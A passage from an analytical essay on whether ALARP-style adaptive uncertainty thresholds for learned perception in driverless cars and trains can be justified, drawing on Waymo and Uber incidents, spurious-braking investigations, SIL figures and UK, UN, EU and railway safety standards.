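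Waymo reported no collisions and finished installing a fix on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the recall had worked.

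The best-documented recent case concerns freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or they prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving.

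The problem continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). At the end of November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways nationwide.

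Construction zones are an especially bad place for an adaptive threshold to fail. The ALARP threshold for an open motorway is fairly loose, because stopping there is so dangerous. In a closed lane there may be people on foot, and stopping may be the safest option. A car that didn't recognise the closure would keep using the looser motorway threshold with workers nearby.

These incidents show that a large commercial fleet can repeatedly misread a dangerous situation, even after a fix aimed at that situation. Calculating q from them would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, and which incidents came from poor recognition and which from wrong priorities.

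### Breaking the circle

Some information about danger needs no learned perception. A vehicle can measure its own speed with wheel sensors and look up its location on a map, and it always knows the time. These inputs would have had mixed success in the cases above:

| Case | Speed | Map, records or schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | 44 mph, so dangerous | No crosswalk and no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, so apparently safe |
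| Pole in Phoenix | Low, so little danger to people | The map lacked the edge that would have kept the car away |
| School buses | 5 mph in the first known case, so apparently safe | School hours would have suggested danger |
| Freeway works | High, so dangerous | A list of closures would have shown the planned works |

Maps and records describe what usually happens at a place, but the woman in Tempe was an exception. A count after the crash found 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch, while 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound road. A system that relaxed its threshold wherever pedestrians were rare would have relaxed it there.

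Speed is a better guide, but the current speed isn't enough. In the school bus case, a car moving at 5 mph may be about to accelerate past the bus, so the threshold should depend on the highest speed the planned manoeuvre will reach.

Information from outside the vehicle can also be used to avoid some situations altogether. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected what might have been impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed, and drove on into it. The car's perception was adequate, but its response was too weak. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes interim weather controls and map changes that keep the cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding. These measures depend on a forecast rather than on a camera recognising water.

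#### A second opinion

Another remedy is to require two separate readings to agree that a situation is safe. If each misreads 1% of dangerous situations and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread one dangerous situation in 10,000. The accepted error probability in dangerous situations then rises by 4%, instead of fivefold with a single reading. If the second reading repeats one in ten of the first's mistakes, the increase is 42%.

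Having several types of sensor does not guarantee independence. The Uber car had radar, lidar and cameras, but it combined them in a single classification process. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a separate emergency braking system, which Uber disabled to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested its system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. In a closed-course reconstruction, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber later changed its radar frequency so both systems could run together.

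Fenn and colleagues consider a monitor with its own sensors, which checks for conditions known to make the main model unreliable, such as poor light. They also report other researchers' objection that the main system will have better perception than any monitor, so the monitor should share the main system's inputs. This objection is weaker when the monitor has an easier task. A light sensor can detect darkness without recognising anything, and a simple radar can detect that something is ahead without classifying it.

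Building a monitor for situations nobody anticipated is much harder. Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. If the logic that chooses between modes also has to reason under uncertainty, assuring it may be as difficult as assuring the original model. They are more hopeful where engineers can specify the logic precisely, because formal verification may then be possible.

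#### Few classes and a strict default

That favours a few broad situation classes with simple rules. Two classes, for example, have only one boundary to test. But broad classes mean the strict threshold will apply in many situations that don't need it.

If the system treats a safe situation as dangerous, it makes some unnecessary stops, which cost 10p each, but if it treats a dangerous situation as safe, it may act on an output with an expected harm of £25 (2.5 in 10,000 × £100,000). The strict threshold should therefore apply whenever the situation's class is in doubt.

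Waymo's June update included a rule of this kind, which makes the car slow down when it detects that it "may be" in a construction zone. Such a rule doesn't help if the car completely misses the cones and signs, because the system then has no reason to suspect a construction zone. A strict default must therefore require positive evidence of safety, and a failure to detect people or cones should not count as such evidence.

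The most dependable evidence is the vehicle's own speed, because the vehicle controls it. A conventional speed limiter could hold the vehicle at walking pace while the looser threshold applies, and restore the strict threshold before allowing it to accelerate. The system would then enforce a safe speed instead of inferring that the surroundings are safe. This removes most of the circularity, but a heavy truck can still crush someone at walking pace, and a vehicle that creeps onto a railway crossing is in danger at any speed. The operator would still have to exclude such vehicles and places in advance.

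### Does a human supervisor justify a looser threshold?

Groß and colleagues allowed ten times as much uncertainty when a human supervised the truck. If the human prevents a share c of the harm that perception errors would otherwise cause, the threshold can rise by a factor of 1/(1 − c) without increasing the expected harm. A factor of ten therefore requires the supervisor to prevent 90% of the harm, and preventing half of it justifies only a factor of two.

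The evidence gives little reason to assume 90%. In Tempe, the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, at one point for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. A system that makes one dangerous error in 100,000 outputs may go a long time without giving its supervisor anything to correct, so better perception could make the supervisor less effective.

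More recent crashes follow the same pattern. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two collisions from early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In San Antonio, a car hit a stationary vehicle at about 75 mph and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph and killed both drivers. In both crashes, neither the supervising driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

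In both cases, a driver just ahead, apparently controlling their own car, had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier, although one of these drivers then lost control. Comparing these drivers with the supervisors isn't a fair test, because the Philadelphia supervisor was also speeding and impaired by drugs or alcohol. Crash investigations leave out every occasion when a supervisor intervened successfully, so they can't show what share of errors people catch. But an operator who wants credit for supervision under ALARP has to provide that figure, and these investigations suggest it could be well below 90%.

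Even an attentive person needs time to respond. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* reports doubts about designs that let drivers look away until the car alerts them, because drivers may need more time to regain awareness than the car's look-ahead provides. A looser threshold would have to allow for this delay, especially at high speed.

Supervision also brings the circularity back, because the vehicle has to detect whether the human is paying attention. Ford's cars used a camera for this, but the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, and that the system could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A threshold that relaxed whenever this system classified the driver as attentive could have relaxed for a driver reading her phone.

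## Where does the comparison with process plants and railways fail?

Even if a vehicle could always assess its danger accurately, it would still differ from a chemical plant or a railway. A plant's operators can usually shut it down safely, and they have long records of how its parts fail. Some of these differences only make the ALARP calculation harder, but others remove a condition that the argument depends on.

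### A policy or a single output?

Under ALARP, a duty holder may spend months deciding on a measure such as a shutdown system, and ONR expects the duty holder to consider the plant's life from construction to decommissioning. A vehicle with ten perception outputs a second has a tenth of a second to compare each one with its threshold, which leaves no time for people to weigh costs against risks.

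The speed of the decision doesn't defeat the comparison, because ALARP should judge the policy of using a certain threshold, not each output. Plants already work this way. Engineers decide in advance at what pressure a vessel will shut down, and they don't reconsider whether shutting down is reasonably practicable when the vessel reaches that pressure. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) sets the expectation that safety systems will start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. The duty holder makes the ALARP case for such a system beforehand.

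Judging the policy changes what the operator has to add up. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), guidance from a British industry group for the process industries, warns against judging risks in small pieces. A 1 in a million yearly risk of death looks broadly acceptable by itself, but a worker who faces 100 separate dangers of that size has a total yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is too high to be broadly acceptable.

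Single outputs are an extreme case of this. On the busy street, the ALARP threshold was 1 in 10 million for a decision that covers 18 seconds, and a missed pedestrian had a 1 in 40 chance of dying. A decision at the threshold therefore carries a 1 in 400 million chance of a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 2,000 hours a year makes 400 million of these 18-second decisions. If all of them were at the threshold, the policy would allow an average of one death a year. An inspector would need to see that total and a realistic estimate of how far below the threshold most decisions are.

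The quantity compared with the threshold is also different. A pressure gauge measures something physical, and engineers know how pressure relates to the danger of a burst. The uncertainty u is an estimate that changes as the vehicle moves. Groß and colleagues point out that engineers who follow the traditional safety standards estimate failure probabilities at design time and usually not during operation. An ALARP case for a threshold therefore also has to cover the method that produces u.

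A vehicle company would also find it much harder than a plant operator to justify keeping an old design. ONR accepts that bringing an old facility up to modern standards is sometimes not reasonably practicable, although the duty holder must still look for partial improvements. Replacing a pressure vessel can mean closing a plant for months. A vehicle company can send a new threshold or a better uncertainty estimator to its whole fleet in a few days, so its main cost is retesting.

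### When the fallback isn't safe

When a protective system shuts a process down, safety engineers call it a trip, or a spurious trip if there was no good reason for it. For most processes, according to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, shutting down is the desired response to an upset. Designers therefore make most protective systems shut the process down if certain parts fail or power is lost, and accept some spurious trips as a side effect.

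Railways can follow the same principle. When the emergency brake stops a train between stations, standing passengers may fall, but the signalling keeps other trains out of that stretch of track. A car that stops in a motorway lane has no such protection from the traffic behind it.

Even in a plant, a spurious trip can do harm. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while operators restore the system. *What is the Spurious Trip?*, a trade article from The Petro Solutions, points out that a trip can also be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. Frequent trips can lead operators to distrust the protective system and bypass it, much as Uber decided to delay emergency braking because of false alarms.

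#### What voting can and cannot do

Plants reduce spurious trips by letting several sensors vote. In a 2-out-of-3 arrangement, the process shuts down if at least two of the three sensors signal a shutdown. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (Qi, Kan and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for the spurious trip rate of any arrangement of this kind.

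A simplified example shows the principle. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given week. If the sensors fail independently, and two false alarms in the same week count as simultaneous, the results are:

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a spurious trip in a week |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
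| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Voting among three sensors reduces both kinds of mistake, which moving the threshold on one sensor cannot do. A plant engineer would therefore consider adding sensors before accepting a poor compromise on the threshold.

The improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. If 10% of each sensor's missed dangers come from a cause that affects all three, the 2-out-of-3 arrangement misses about 0.12% of real dangers, four times as many as it would with independent failures. Three camera models trained on the same images may share far more than 10% of their mistakes. The same may be true of successive frames from one camera.

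#### Unneeded braking on the road

In a car, the closest equivalent of a spurious trip is braking for something that isn't there. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) closes the US road safety regulator's investigation of this problem in 695,000 Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The investigation ran from February 2022 to 29 June 2026 and ended without a recall. It covered Tesla's driver-assistance features but not the separate emergency braking system.

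NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports and no crashes. A car on a fast road typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the investigation, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

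Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. An engineer would expect that after removing a second type of sensor, although the timing doesn't prove the cause. In early 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

Other investigations found more harm. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers a fleet of only 258 driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers two Honda models, and the agency had already upgraded an investigation of two other Honda models in 2024. The Honda figures are counts of reports that may relate to the alleged defect.

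| Vehicles | Crashes | Incidents with injuries | Stage of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without action |
| Zoox driverless vehicles | 4 | 3 | Closed in March 2025 after a recall |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 3 | 3 | Opened in January 2025 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 47 | 93 | Upgraded in 2024 |

In the last row, at least 46 of the incidents with injuries involved no reported crash, so the braking itself may have hurt people.

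All four Zoox collisions involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists and cyclists. In one case that Zoox described to NHTSA, a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind and moved across the lane, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. Needless braking can therefore injure the people outside the vehicle whom a strict threshold is meant to protect.

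We can infer little from the Tesla record about R, the expected harm from one fallback, because we don't know how many braking events there were. If the 25,900 reports covered every event, zero crashes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate as high as about 1 in 8,600. If each crash caused one slight injury, R could be as much as £2.42. But most drivers probably never reported the braking. If every car braked this way ten times, there were about 7 million events, and R would be below 1p.

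On the busy street, an R of 0.9p gives an ALARP threshold of about 1 in 5 million, while £2.42 gives about 1 in 41,000. The difference depends on the number of harmless braking events, which nobody counted. The Tesla cars also had a driver who could cancel the braking, so R could be higher in a driverless vehicle that brakes the same way.

This ability to cancel is the opposite of nuclear practice. ONR wants a design in which operators can start a safety system but cannot override it when it has acted correctly. That makes sense if shutting down is nearly always safer than carrying on. ONR also wants plants to need no human action for about 30 minutes, although simpler facilities may justify less. A parked delivery robot could fall back on calling a human, but a moving car can't wait anywhere near 30 minutes for one.

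Braking can itself be dangerous, which complicates the comparison but doesn't invalidate it, because ONR's guidance already counts spurious activation as a risk and the ALARP formula includes R. But a vehicle's designers can't adopt the rule of shutting down whenever there is doubt, so they need a fallback that suits the vehicle's location. They could also specify a maximum rate of needless fallbacks alongside the uncertainty threshold, a requirement that The Petro Solutions attributes to IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard.

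### From errors per output to harm per hour

Groß and colleagues assumed a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for a supervised truck. At ten outputs a second, this allows an average of up to 0.36 dangerous errors an hour, which looks far too loose beside industrial requirements. A continuously operating safety function at SIL 3, normally the strictest grade in process plants (SIL 4 is rare there), must have less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The two limits differ by a factor of 3.6 million.

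The SIL figure counts failures of a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve or brake. A single wrong perception output is not usually such a failure, because the next output often corrects it.

The threshold is also the maximum error probability for an accepted output. Most accepted outputs on an ordinary drive should have a much lower error probability, so the average matters more than the threshold for estimating the hourly rate.

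And errors tend to come in runs. A run of 20 wrong outputs is one event lasting two seconds, so counting it as 20 failures would exaggerate how often something goes wrong. But it is far more dangerous than 20 isolated errors spread over a week. The conversion has to allow for both effects:

dangerous failures per hour = (N × p̄ / L) × f

Here N is the number of accepted outputs per hour, p̄ is their average probability of a dangerous error, and L is the average number of wrong outputs in a run. Dividing by L converts the number of wrong outputs into the number of runs. The last term, f, is the probability that a run makes the vehicle fail to brake in time.

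The next table applies the formula to two invented perception models. Both have the same average error probability, but one makes isolated errors and the other makes errors in runs of two seconds.

| | Isolated errors | Two-second runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs per hour, N | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Average error probability, p̄ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Wrong outputs per hour | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
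| Wrong outputs in a run, L | 1 | 20 |
| Runs per hour | 0.0036 | 0.00018 |
| Chance that a run prevents timely braking, f | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Dangerous failures in 10 million hours | 0.36 | 180 |

The model with isolated errors meets the SIL 3 limit of one failure in 10 million hours, while the other model's failure rate is 180 times that limit. Engineers can't use u to tell the two models apart if they calculate it separately for each output. Groß and colleagues list the dependence between uncertainties at different time steps as an open issue, along with the dependence between different perception components.

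The operator estimates harm by multiplying the number of failures by the average harm per failure. Suppose 1 failure in 20 kills someone, and the fleet again drives 2 million hours a year. If errors came in two-second runs, the fleet would have 36 dangerous failures and cause 1.8 deaths a year, compared with one death in about 278 years if errors were isolated. The length of the runs could therefore change an ALARP judgement about the threshold, and engineers would have to measure it on recorded drives.

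Engineers can avoid part of this conversion by estimating uncertainty over a longer period. The traffic-sign wrapper, for example, combined several images of each sign.

Plants often state reliability as the probability that a safety function fails when it is needed. This measure applies if the function is needed less than about once a year, and at SIL 3 it must be below 1 in 1,000. The counterpart for a vehicle is the share of pedestrians it misses. Based on HSE's limit on individual risk, the suggested ceiling for that share on the quiet road was 1 in 25,000, which is 25 times lower than the SIL 3 limit.

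That ceiling is much stricter than 1 in 1,000, but a vehicle relies on its perception far more often than a plant relies on its shutdown system. If a plant needs its shutdown system once every ten years and the system fails 1 time in 1,000, the plant will have an uncontrolled accident about once in 10,000 years. A vehicle that meets someone in its path ten times a day and misses 1 in 25,000 will miss someone about every seven years. A SIL figure therefore can't serve as an uncertainty threshold until someone has worked out how often the vehicle relies on its perception and what happens when that perception is wrong.

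### Less evidence and no settled practice

A plant engineer can estimate how often a type of valve sticks from the records of many similar valves, and the valve will probably behave much the same next year. But a perception model may change with the next update. Tesla's switch to cameras alone and its later software updates both appear to have changed how often its cars braked when there was no hazard.

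Even an unchanged model has to operate in new conditions. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. The paper treats safety assurance as an attempt to ensure that decisions are made under risk, rather than uncertainty, wherever certainty is impossible. But it describes urban traffic as difficult, if not impossible, to model completely.

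ALARP calculations require probabilities, which a wrapper can provide only for conditions that the test data cover. A million more tests in dry daylight would not help to estimate how often the model fails to recognise an overturned truck. The paper therefore treats the statistical precision of the evidence separately from its completeness.

A plant operator who lacks good probabilities can often rely on relevant good practice, but little exists for learned perception. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* found no industry consensus in 2023 on which methods are sufficient for evaluating a learned function in safety-critical use. ONR considers good practice "less helpful" in novel circumstances, where it is usually only a starting point for a more detailed case.

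The lack of established good practice weakens the comparison more than any other difference. The 61508 Association summarises HSE's position as expecting cost-benefit analysis to aid the decision where good practice doesn't exist. But that analysis depends on the same missing probabilities, and the regulators don't accept it as the sole argument. The operator therefore has to rely on the calculation where its inputs are least reliable.

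#### Are plant estimates any better?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that many estimates for plants are also weak, including the accident frequencies that HSE warns about. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* reports weaknesses in the formulas for spurious trips. The 61508 Association says that estimates of how likely a serious injury is compared with a death are very subjective.

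Shared failures are an even better example. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* explains that engineers often assume a certain fraction of failures will occur close together because of a shared cause. Outside the nuclear industry, there had been few systematic attempts to check this assumption against experience. In the voting example, raising that fraction from zero to 10% quadrupled the number of missed dangers. If regulators accept ALARP cases that rest on such assumptions, they can't reject a perception threshold just because its inputs are uncertain.

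A vehicle fleet can also collect evidence faster than a plant. No plant operator can check by observation whether an explosion has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, but 1,000 vehicles drive 2 million hours in a year. That is enough to measure how often braking causes harm and to reveal moderately rare failures, but not the rarest ones. To support a limit of one failure in 10 million hours at 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive for 15 years without a failure, and without any update that undermined the earlier evidence.

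The reply helps, but two problems remain. First, copies of a perception model share every flaw. A company with 1,000 valves, each with a 1% chance of sticking, can expect about ten to stick, usually at different times. But if a model can't recognise an overturned truck, none of the 1,000 vehicles that use it can, so an estimate that is too low affects the whole fleet at once.

The other problem is how much of the safety argument remains valid after a change. ONR allows a finished plant to serve as the template for the next one, generally without reopening the earlier ALARP arguments, if the overall risk is low and the duty holder takes account of what it has learned. A retrained model is not a copy in this sense, and even a partial update can change behaviour elsewhere, as it did with Waymo's cars around school buses. After each update, a company would have to show which parts of its old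 evidence still apply, and keep a stricter threshold where it can't.

The lack of evidence is less serious for simple tasks in controlled places. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes earlier work that built a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function, because the researchers could determine the relevant properties of the model and its surroundings with high certainty. A robot in a fenced factory cell, or a train on a line with barriers, may come close to those conditions. An operator there could estimate the probabilities and fall back on stopping, much as a plant operator does. A car on a public street usually has neither advantage, so its operator should rely less on the calculated threshold and more on measures that work even when u is wrong, such as a lower speed.

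## Which laws and standards would accept such a threshold?

An operator who can justify an adaptive threshold under ALARP must still satisfy whoever approves the vehicle, train or machine, and few approval authorities use ALARP. In Great Britain nearly every employer has an ALARP duty, and Australian rail operators have a similar one. A company that runs driverless taxis is an employer, so the British duty plausibly protects the people its vehicles pass. But the company also needs permission to put those vehicles on the road, and the rules for granting permission use other tests.

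### Is ALARP compatible with European law?

In 2005 the European Commission asked the EU's highest court to rule that Britain had breached a 1989 directive by requiring employers to ensure workers' safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) records the Commission's objection that this phrase weakened the directive, which requires employers to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work". The directive's preamble says purely economic considerations should not come before safety, whereas the gross disproportion test lets an employer cite cost as a defence. A working party on the directive had also rejected a British and Irish request to include the phrase.

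The British government replied that the defence is narrow, because the employer has to prove gross disproportion.

The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved it or explained clearly enough what the duty required apart from liability after an accident. The directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and the Commission accepted that employers need not eliminate all risk. Britain therefore kept its test, but the Court never held that weighing cost against safety satisfies the directive. The judgment concerns employers and workers, so it is of little use to a company seeking approval to sell a driverless vehicle in France.

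### Three other definitions of acceptable risk

GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in use. Suppose a port's driverless trucks follow buried wires and injure 4 people in 10 million hours, 1 in a collision and 3 with dropped loads. Over the same hours, new camera-guided trucks would injure 2 people in collisions and 1 with a dropped load. The new trucks would pass because total injuries fall from 4 to 3, even though collision injuries double.

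Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits how much a technical system may add to the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is older children. That rate is usually taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year and the allowed addition a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than HSE's limit for the public. For the resident of the quiet road who steps in front of a vehicle 100 times a year, HSE's limit allowed the vehicles to fail to detect 1 pedestrian in 25,000, while MEM would allow 1 in 250,000.

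The invented figures below illustrate a positive risk balance, meaning fewer crashes on average than human drivers. They are injuries per 10 million miles of mixed driving:

| Place | Human drivers | Fleet with one strict threshold | Fleet with a looser threshold at low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy streets | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Car parks | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 10 |

The fleet with the looser threshold has a positive risk balance, because 10 is less than 15, but it injures more people in car parks than human drivers do.

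All three criteria allow an adaptive threshold, since each limits a total and lets the risk vary within it. None of them includes the cost of further improvement. Under ALARP, the operator of the last fleet would also have to show that preventing the 3 extra injuries in car parks would cost grossly more than it was worth.

### Driverless vehicles in Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that is able to drive itself safely and legally, and a statement of safety principles will guide the decision. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, sets the standard at the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The full framework is expected in late 2027, according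 to a summary of government correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026).

The proposed standard is higher than a positive risk balance, because that balance is measured against average drivers, who include people who are drunk or distracted. The standard still needs interpretation, and the Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering defining it by drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners.

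The government decided against a numerical target, partly because showing that a fleet met it would take too much evidence. About 5 people die on British roads for every billion miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, its operator would need about 600 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 40,000 miles a year would take 15 years to cover that distance. The government also notes that safety varies between types of road, which makes it hard to choose a benchmark, and that crash statistics only become available after vehicles are authorised.

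The consultation cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. That is good evidence about average safety, but a system that is safe on average can still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation, such as the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered in 2026.

Under several of the ten draft principles, a vehicle should adapt to the road and weather, "maintain safe margins", and respond to hazards in a way that suits the context. A careful driver might creep through an empty car park after a quick look but wait for a clear view outside a school, so an adaptive threshold fits this standard fairly well.

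Other principles would restrict such a threshold. The sixth rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, which could exclude the fleet that injures more people in car parks. The same principle also includes seeking to minimise risk. Taken literally, that would mean never driving, so someone will have to decide how much reduction is enough, and ALARP would be a natural way to decide that in Britain. The tenth principle requires comparisons with human drivers to use data from comparable places and circumstances, so an operator could not defend its record in car parks with figures from motorways.

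Most of the evidence would describe how the vehicle behaves in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework driving examiners use. An examiner would check whether the vehicle slowed near a hidden crossing, and might never see the value of u. The developer would need the uncertainty threshold mainly to explain why the vehicle behaves well in cases nobody tested.

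### International rules for driverless vehicles

The British standard matches the one in a new UN regulation that is not yet in force. The UN's forum on vehicle rules voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the draft becomes UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027.

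A manufacturer will have to show that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) lists an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring among the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the negotiations, states that the rules rely more on these processes and a safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A parallel global regulation serves countries with other approval systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of that regulation as centred on a safety case showing that any remaining risk is below an "unreasonable risk" threshold.

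This approach leaves considerable room for an adaptive threshold, because the manufacturer can argue for one in its safety case. It also leaves approval authorities with a difficult judgement. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which a manufacturer would explain how it applies the "competent and careful" standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The manufacturer could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or assess the vehicle's behaviour directly. In November the negotiators submitted a wider guidance document to the UN forum. The document covers the structure of safety cases (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

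Two papers from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), point to problems with an adaptive threshold. The European Commission used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test measurements that could warn of a crash. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trucks that follow more closely whenever their friction estimate is good would look more dangerous on this measure, so their operator would have to explain why the warning was misleading.

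The other paper, from Japan, concerns end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a system may have no separate "path clear" output to compare with a perception threshold. Its makers would then need another way to limit the risk from uncertain perception.

#### The EU and the ISO standards

The EU already has approval rules for some fully automated vehicles, including shuttles in a predefined area and automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". This is a form of positive risk balance, but it is unclear whether safer driving on busy streets could compensate for more injuries in car parks, because "overall" suggests that it could and "comparable situations"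 suggests that it couldn't. The European Commission has amended the regulation since 2022, so an applicant should check the current wording.

The same text allows a control strategy that responds to conditions such as bad weather or a slippery road, for example by reducing the maximum speed, so safety measures can vary while the vehicle drives. But its examples add caution when conditions get worse, which gives weaker support to an operator who wants to remove caution when conditions improve. The manufacturer supplies its own acceptance criteria, test evidence and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

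ISO 21448, the standard on hazards caused by a design's limits, requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk but lets them choose the values. It mentions ALARP, GAMAB, MEM and a positive risk balance as principles they can use, so a threshold derived from ALARP could support a case under this standard. The manufacturer would also need evidence from known dangerous scenarios and from a search for unknown ones.

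ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the road vehicle standards to AI components and the errors in their outputs. It requires a safety argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, but it does not specify a value for u. A manufacturer that varied the threshold would also have to heed the ISO 26262 warning against dividing situations too finely.

### Driverless trains

The EU's common safety method gives railways three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, examine how each would work for learned obstacle detection.

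The simplest way to justify such a threshold would be to follow an established code of practice, but none exists yet for safety-critical machine learning. EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, describes ALARP, GAMAB and MEM as possible acceptance principles but doesn't require any of them. EN 50716, the railway software standard, mentions AI but gives no guidance on how to certify it.

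A railway can also estimate the risk explicitly from the frequency and severity of accidents. This method allows the most flexibility for an adaptive threshold. Earlier studies arrived at integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, though SIL 3 was exceptional. The German research project safe.trAIn considers it appropriate for the system to fail in 1% of the cases where it is needed.

That is far looser than the figures for pedestrians on a busy street, but a train rarely meets an obstacle, just as an industrial plant rarely needs its shutdown system.

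The third route is comparison with a similar system. Existing driverless metros are poor references because they run in protected surroundings, so the industry is discussing a comparison with human drivers. According to one study that Thomas and Conrad cite, drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they often have too little time to see the obstacle and stop.

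Using a human driver as the reference could therefore justify a loose standard. Suppose a human driver of a fast train avoids 30% of collisions and perfect detection would avoid 35%. A system that missed 1 in 7 of the collisions avoidable with perfect detection would still match the driver. At low speed, a train can nearly always stop in time, so almost every missed obstacle is a collision that better perception would have prevented. The threshold may need to be stricter at low speed for this reason.

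Thomas and Conrad also discuss dividing the operating conditions into many small classes, each with its own requirements and tests. An engineer could give each class its own threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% takes about 300 independent tests without a failure, so 50 classes would need about 15,000. That is feasible, but the tests in every class would have to include real or convincingly simulated obstacles. The safety goals also include avoiding unjustified emergency braking, so a railway would have to report needless fallbacks as well as missed obstacles.

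### Machinery and the AI Act

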